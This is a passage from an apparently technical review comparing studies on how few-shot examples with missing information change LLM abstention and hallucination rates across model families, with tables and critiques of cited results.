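About a quarter of their questions had no answer, so the factor for their test is 4. If only 10% of a clinic's records lack an allergy entry, an invented allergy status would have to be at least 12 times as bad as a missed allergy. That is hard to argue, given how dangerous a missed allergy can be. It might be easier to argue this about a follow-up date, since an invented date could make a patient miss an appointment, while "not documented" would probably just lead to a phone call.

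The factor varies a lot between models. For Llama 4 Scout, which gave many false answers before it saw the unanswerable example, the factor would be between 5 and 6 if 10% of records lacked the item. For Gemini 3 Flash, the example increased omissions without reducing false answers, so it wasn't worth adding no matter how much worse a false answer is than an omission.

An instruction can have a much better ratio of benefit to harm. In *AbstentionOPSD*, a two-sided instruction raised Qwen3-4B's needless abstention by 0.6 points and improved its handling of unanswerable problems by 27.8 points. If 10% of records lacked the item, the instruction would be worth using even if an invention were only a fifth as bad as an omission. This estimate treats every failure on an unanswerable problem as an invention, and the task is very different from writing medical summaries. The comparison also favours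 the instruction, because *AbstentionOPSD* added it to a prompt that had none, while Sinha and McDonald added their example to a prompt that already had an instruction. Still, the result suggests trying a two-sided instruction first and adding an example only if the paired test shows that the model still invents content or gets the wording wrong.

Readers' satisfaction is a poor guide for choosing between prompts. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that people may prefer even a wrong answer to a refusal. Seeing the system refuse some questions also didn't lead them to rate its definite answers as more accurate. A clinic that chose its prompt by asking doctors which summaries they liked best could therefore pick the prompt that produces the most invented details.

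## Why does the effect differ between model families?

The effect seems to differ mainly because models abstain at different rates before they see any examples. A model that rarely abstains may do so more often after seeing some examples of abstention, while a model that already abstains a lot may do so less. Size affects how readily a model follows examples, but it doesn't predict whether the model will abstain more or less. We found no experiment that compares examples with complete information and examples with missing information in models that differ in only one respect, so the evidence for each explanation is indirect.

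### Five examples for GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral 7B

Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, found a sharp contrast between two models. They used 1,000 exam-style multiple-choice questions from MMLU and added the option "I Don't Know/None of the above" to each. In half of the questions, they replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, so abstaining was the right response.

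GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral 7B each answered the questions with no examples and with five examples. Some prompts had no instruction to abstain, and some warned the model to abstain if it had any doubt. A stronger warning added that the user would go to prison for the model's mistakes. Each cell gives the percentage with no examples, then with five.

| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo: unanswerable questions declined | GPT-4 Turbo: answerable questions right | Mistral 7B: unanswerable questions declined | Mistral 7B: answerable questions right |
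|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only, no instruction | 26.0 → 34.2 | 77.0 → 79.8 | 18.6 → 18.6 | 46.6 → 46.2 |
| Answer only, warning | 38.6 → 39.8 | 75.0 → 78.2 | 71.4 → 46.6 | 26.6 → 39.6 |
| Answer only, strong warning | 44.2 → 48.0 | 76.0 → 75.2 | 30.0 → 37.0 | 45.2 → 47.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no instruction | 39.4 → 43.6 | 80.8 → 83.0 | 26.2 → 17.8 | 47.0 → 46.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, warning | 59.0 → 59.2 | 79.2 → 78.8 | 55.4 → 45.4 | 34.2 → 37.4 |
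| Step-by-step reasoning, strong warning | 57.4 → 61.6 | 76.4 → 78.4 | 49.2 → 37.6 | 43.8 → 43.4 |

Madhusudhan and colleagues also tried three prompts in which the models rated their own confidence. Across all nine prompts, adding examples made GPT-4 Turbo decline more unanswerable questions, but it made Mistral decline fewer in seven of them. The researchers conclude that larger models benefit from examples and that smaller ones may do worse with them.

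Mistral's largest drops look less harmful if we also count needless abstentions, which we can work out from the reported totals. With the ordinary warning, Mistral declined 57% of the answerable questions when given no examples and 17% when given five. The examples removed more needless abstentions than correct ones, but many of the answers that replaced them were wrong, and the share of Mistral's answers that were right fell from 37% to 29%. The warning had made Mistral abstain on most questions, and the examples partly undid that.

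The researchers don't say whether any of the five examples had "I Don't Know" as the right answer, so this isn't a test of absence examples. If all five had ordinary answers, the output-frequency account would predict Mistral's drop but not GPT-4 Turbo's rise. If some showed an abstention, Mistral's drop would need explaining instead.

The contrast also can't show that model size is the cause. GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral 7B come from different developers, who used different training data and methods, and the researchers tested no other models with examples.

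### Larger models follow examples more readily

If a model habitually fills every field, it has to override that habit to follow an example with missing information. The 2023 paper *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* tested how well models can override a habit by giving them classification examples with the labels reversed, so that a glowing film review was labelled "negative". A model that followed the examples would reverse its own answers and score below 50% against the true labels.

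When the labels in the examples were reversed, small models mostly kept to the labels' usual meanings, while large models followed the examples. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a later relative of GPT-3, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label reversed. The same pattern appeared in PaLM, a Google model whose three versions had the same training data and differed only in size, from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters. Size itself therefore seems to matter for this ability.

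The researchers also replaced the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", so a model had to learn which inputs went with which word. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, and extra examples helped large models more. A larger model should therefore be better at learning when to write "not documented". Size may partly explain why random labels did so little harm in Min and colleagues' test, since GPT-3, the largest model they used, couldn't fully reverse its answers in this study.

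But a larger model may also have less to learn from examples. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) found that four examples improved text classification much more for smaller models than for large ones. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), examples raised the accuracy of Llama 2 Chat 7B by 28.7% and of Claude 3 Haiku by 25.1%, while most of the strongest models hardly changed and Claude 3 Opus lost 6.8%. Neither result concerns invented content, but they show that a model can be good at following examples without gaining much from them.

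In one extraction test, model size and family made little difference. In *ExtractGPT*, Brinkmann, Shraga and Bizer (2023) had models list product attributes, such as brand and colour, from the titles of online offers. They instructed the models to write "n/a" for any attribute the title didn't mention. They then added ten examples, chosen for their similarity to the new product. On AE-110K, one of their two datasets, the scores changed as follows:

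| Model | F1, no examples | F1, ten examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.3 | 80.4 | 24.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.8 | 81.7 | 23.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 58.9 | 84.0 | 25.1 |

Most of these examples probably had missing values. The example printed in the paper is for a children's toothbrush, with "n/a" for its material. AE-110K has about ten attributes per product category, but the products in the set that supplied the examples had fewer than three known values each. If all the examples followed the printed format, a typical one would have had about seven attributes marked "n/a".

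We can't credit the gains to the gaps in the examples, because Brinkmann and colleagues didn't test complete examples or report invented values separately. The examples also showed the models how to write the values, and they helped GPT-4 give the right flavour for a chicory coffee, which it had previously marked "n/a". But three models from two families gained almost exactly the same amount, which suggests that family matters less when the task has fixed fields and a clear rule for empty ones.

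### The same method can push models in opposite directions

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested a much wider range of models on medical exam questions. Every question had an option to abstain, but the prompt didn't tell the model when to use it. They also made a second version of each question by removing the fact that mattered most for the answer. They compared prompts with no examples to prompts with four examples chosen for their similarity to the question.

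In the complete version of the questions, every example had an ordinary answer. In the version with a missing fact, the examples came from a pool in which "Abstain" was the right answer a quarter of the time. The table shows the share of questions from MedQA, one of two test sets, on which each of six models abstained with no examples and with four.

| Model | Complete questions, ordinary examples | Key fact missing, some abstention examples |
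|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38% → 12% | 49% → 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 13% → 9% | 21% → 30% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8% → 6% | 13% → 29% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 22% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% → 1% | 4% → 7% |
| Phi-4 | 1% → 1% | 3% → 9% |

In the last column, neither model size nor family predicts whether examples increase or decrease abstention. With examples, the larger Qwen 2.5 model abstained more and the smaller one less, while the reverse was true of the Qwen 3 models. These changes were large, although Machcha and colleagues report that examples had a negligible effect on abstention overall.

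How often a model abstains without examples is a better guide to their effect. The researchers ran this test on 17 open models, which anyone can download. All four that had abstained on more than a quarter of the incomplete questions abstained less often with examples. All eight that had abstained on fewer than 10% abstained more often, although a few of these rises were tiny. This roughly fits the output-frequency account, which predicts that examples pull each model towards the rate of abstention they show.

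The example pool may have contributed to the difference between models. Half of its questions lacked a key fact, but only half of those had "Abstain" as the answer, while the rest kept their ordinary answers. A model could learn from these examples that abstention is fairly common, but would have difficulty learning that a missing fact is the reason for it. If the pool had always paired a missing fact with abstention, the models might have agreed more.

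About a third of these prompts may also have had no abstention example at all, if the similarity search ignored the answers.

We can't tell from these figures whether the models became better at choosing when to abstain. The two columns differ in both the questions and the examples, and the researchers didn't score each abstention as right or wrong. Doctors can sometimes answer an incomplete question without the missing fact, and annotators thought abstention was appropriate for 38 of the 49 incomplete questions they reviewed.

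The paper reports an abstention rate of exactly zero for all four GPT models in every condition. This could be due to the models or to how the researchers extracted the answers, but in either case the result doesn't show how examples affect the GPT family.

### Instruction tuning can strengthen old habits

Instruction tuning is extra training on tasks that come with written instructions. Google made a tuned version of PaLM, called Flan-PaLM, at each of the three sizes, so comparing the two models at the same size comes close to isolating the effect of tuning.

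Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, was better than PaLM at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", especially at the smallest size, but worse at going against the usual meanings of words. In the reversed-label experiment, when every label was flipped, PaLM's accuracy against the original labels fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM's never fell below the 50% expected from guessing. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) also found that instruction-tuned models couldn't follow reversed labels, and that further training with arbitrary symbols as labels improved learning from examples.

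Tuning could make absence examples more or less effective. A tuned model may easily learn a new marker, such as an unusual phrase for missing allergies. But if it learned in training to always give a helpful answer, an example may not be enough to stop it from doing so when information is missing. An example also adds little if the model already marks missing information, as GPT-4.1 did in Fatehi and colleagues' study.

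Models of similar size can differ greatly in how often they hallucinate. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about things that don't exist. When asked for a date connected with an invented term, Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated in 0.9% of cases and Mistral 7B in 32.1%. The same example with missing information would therefore have much more room to reduce hallucination in Mistral than in Llama. The gap was narrower when the question was about the invented term's meaning (26.4% for Llama and 54.6% for Mistral), so a model's tendency to hallucinate also depends on what the user asks for.

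Instruction tuning does not explain the differences by itself. OPT-IML and Flan-T5 were both instruction-tuned, but complete examples made OPT-IML worse at spotting unanswerable questions and Flan-T5 better. In Shukor and colleagues' tests of image models, the instruction-tuned version of IDEFICS invented fewer objects than the untuned one, but extra captioning examples hardly changed how many objects either version invented.

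### Training to reason before answering

Some newer models are rewarded in training for working through a problem before they answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in 2025 that few-shot prompts lowered the performance of its reasoning model R1. If that were true of reasoning models in general, adding any example, including one with missing information, could make them perform worse.

*Absurd World* (2026) found a similar drop in a later version of R1. On a set of logic puzzles, the model scored a perfect 1.00 without examples and between 0.88 and 0.98 with them, depending on the puzzle's rules. Some models without reasoning training lost more. On one set of rules, Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 0.89 to 0.67, and Gemma 2 27B scored only 0.07 with examples. Qwen 2.5 72B stayed close to perfect. Reasoning training therefore can't be the main cause of the drop.

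A simpler explanation, suggested by *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), is that a strong model that already understands the task gains little from worked examples and may be distracted by them. The researchers gave strong models worked solutions to mathematics problems as examples. In most cases the models did as well or better without them, and the researchers concluded that the examples served mainly to show the output format.

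These results all concern accuracy on problems that have answers. An absence example instead shows what the user wants when there is no answer, and a model can't work out the user's conventions by reasoning. Reasoning might still make the example less necessary. In Madhusudhan and colleagues' test, asking GPT-4 Turbo to reason step by step raised the share of unanswerable questions it declined from 26.0% to 39.4%, while adding five examples raised it only to 34.2%. Adding the examples to the step-by-step prompt raised the share by another 4.2 points. Reasoning models are trained to reason rather than just prompted to, so this result is only weak evidence about them.

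Machcha and colleagues report that Qwen models abstained slightly less with their "thinking mode" on. This would be more direct evidence, but the figures look wrong. For Qwen 3 8B on AMBOSS, their other set of medical questions, every accuracy and abstention rate listed for thinking mode is the midpoint between the model's results with no examples and with four. The researchers may have averaged the wrong results, so we can't use this comparison to judge how reasoning affects abstention.

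Current models do still respond to examples of missing answers, as nearly all of those in Sinha and McDonald's test did.

### Noticing that something is missing

Differences in how well models detect missing information could also explain why an example with missing information helps one model and not another. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (Taveekitworachai, Abdullah and Thawonmas, 2024) tested something close to this by telling models to use the information in an "Examples" section that the prompt did not contain. A careful model would point out that the section was missing.

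The researchers saw only GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro do so. The other models went ahead with the task, and many of them did better than with an ordinary prompt. PaLM 2, for example, improved on seven of eight datasets. Taveekitworachai and colleagues suggest that the size of the improvement could be used to measure how prone a model is to hallucination.

The chat version of Gemini Pro's score rose by 44.6% on one set of mathematics problems and fell by 64.0% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The researchers attribute the fall to the model refusing to continue once it detected that the examples were missing. The model apparently detected the gap in one task but not in the other, so detection may depend on the task as much as on the model family.

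Training after pretraining also made a difference. On a set of high-school reading questions, the imaginary examples raised the score of Llama 2 7B by 14.8% and lowered that of its chat version by 16.0%. Size and developer can't explain the difference, since both versions share them. But the score doesn't show whether the chat version noticed the missing section or the instruction merely confused it.

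In *Mind the data gap*, Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025) gave ten models a list of laboratory results from medical records and asked them to estimate risks such as a patient's chance of dying in hospital. One version of the list left out missing tests, while another marked each one as "not measured during observation window". Some prompts also told the model to consider why a test might be missing.

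Marking the gaps helped some models and harmed others. GPT-OSS 20B became better at predicting long hospital stays but worse at predicting deaths. Qwen 3 14B, a model of similar size, gave less reliable probabilities on every task when the prompt told it to consider the missing tests.

The researchers explain with a short derivation how extra information can make a prediction worse:

change in error = change for an ideal predictor + change in the model's shortfall from that ideal

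An ideal predictor never does worse with more information, so marking a gap either lowers its error or leaves it unchanged. A real model may misuse the information and fall further short of the ideal predictor. Marking a gap helps only if the ideal predictor's error falls by more than the model's shortfall grows. An example with marked missing information could fail for the same reason, if a model detects the marker but misinterprets it.

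Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that larger models benefit more from marked gaps, but their evidence is weak. None of their estimates of how the effect changed with model size was statistically significant. All six estimates for the reliability of the probabilities favoured larger models, but four of the six for the ability to rank patients by risk favoured smaller models. The models also came from several developers, so the analysis can't fully separate the effect of size from that of training. None of the prompts had worked examples, so the study bears on whether models detect and use gaps, not on whether they learn from an example with missing information.

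### Measuring how much the prompt and the model matter

Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, propose two scores for separating the effects of the prompt and the model. If H is the hallucination rate for one prompt and one model, the scores are:

Prompt Sensitivity of a model = (1 ÷ n) × Σ |H for each prompt − the model's average H|, summed over n prompts

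Model Variability for a prompt = (1 ÷ m) × Σ |H for each model − the prompt's average H|, summed over m models

If a model hallucinates in 20%, 30% and 40% of cases with three prompts, its average rate is 30%. Its Prompt Sensitivity is the average difference from that rate, (0.10 + 0 + 0.10) ÷ 3, or about 0.067 (6.7 percentage points).

The researchers tested five models with five kinds of prompt. They classed scores as high or low relative to the median, which was 0.079 for Prompt Sensitivity and 0.057 for Model Variability.

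| Model | Average hallucination rate | Prompt Sensitivity | Model Variability | Researchers' view of the main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 31.3% | 0.091 | 0.045 | Prompt |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 28.4% | 0.083 | 0.062 | Both |
| "Gwen" | 26.7% | 0.079 | 0.057 | Both |
| Mistral 7B | 25.8% | 0.078 | 0.053 | Both |
| DeepSeek 67B | 23.2% | 0.060 | 0.080 | Model |

These labels are not well supported. Mistral is below both medians, so under the researchers' own rule its hallucinations should count as unclassified. The formula for Model Variability gives one score per prompt, but the table has one per model, and it's unclear how the researchers got from one to the other. They also report results for GPT-4 but state in their limitations that they didn't evaluate it.

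Even a sound Prompt Sensitivity score wouldn't show how a model responds to examples with missing information. The few-shot prompt that Anh-Hoang and colleagues print has two complete examples, the capitals of Germany and Italy, and then asks for the capital of Switzerland. Another of the five prompts is deliberately misleading and suggests that the Swiss capital is Geneva, so a high score may mean only that a model tends to accept a user's mistake.

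The score also does not show the direction of a change, which anyone choosing a prompt needs to know. The same formula gives similar scores for Qwen 3 8B (0.079) and 14B (0.091) when applied to their abstention rates on MedQA questions with a missing fact, using the prompts with no examples and with four. But with the examples, the 8B model abstained more than twice as often as it did without them, and the 14B model about a third as often.

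### What Google advises

Google Cloud's developer guide *Include few-shot examples* recommends specific and varied examples and warns that the right number depends on the model. Too few may have no effect, and too many may make the model follow them too closely. The guide also recommends always adding clear instructions, because without them a model may pick up an unintended pattern. This is consistent with the evidence from models that learned to leave a field blank regardless of the source.

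The guide doesn't discuss missing information. Its sample task is to extract technical specifications from product descriptions, and its example lists a wireless router's name, speed, frequencies and security protocol, all of which are in the description. A user who followed that pattern for medical summaries would show the model only examples with every line filled in.
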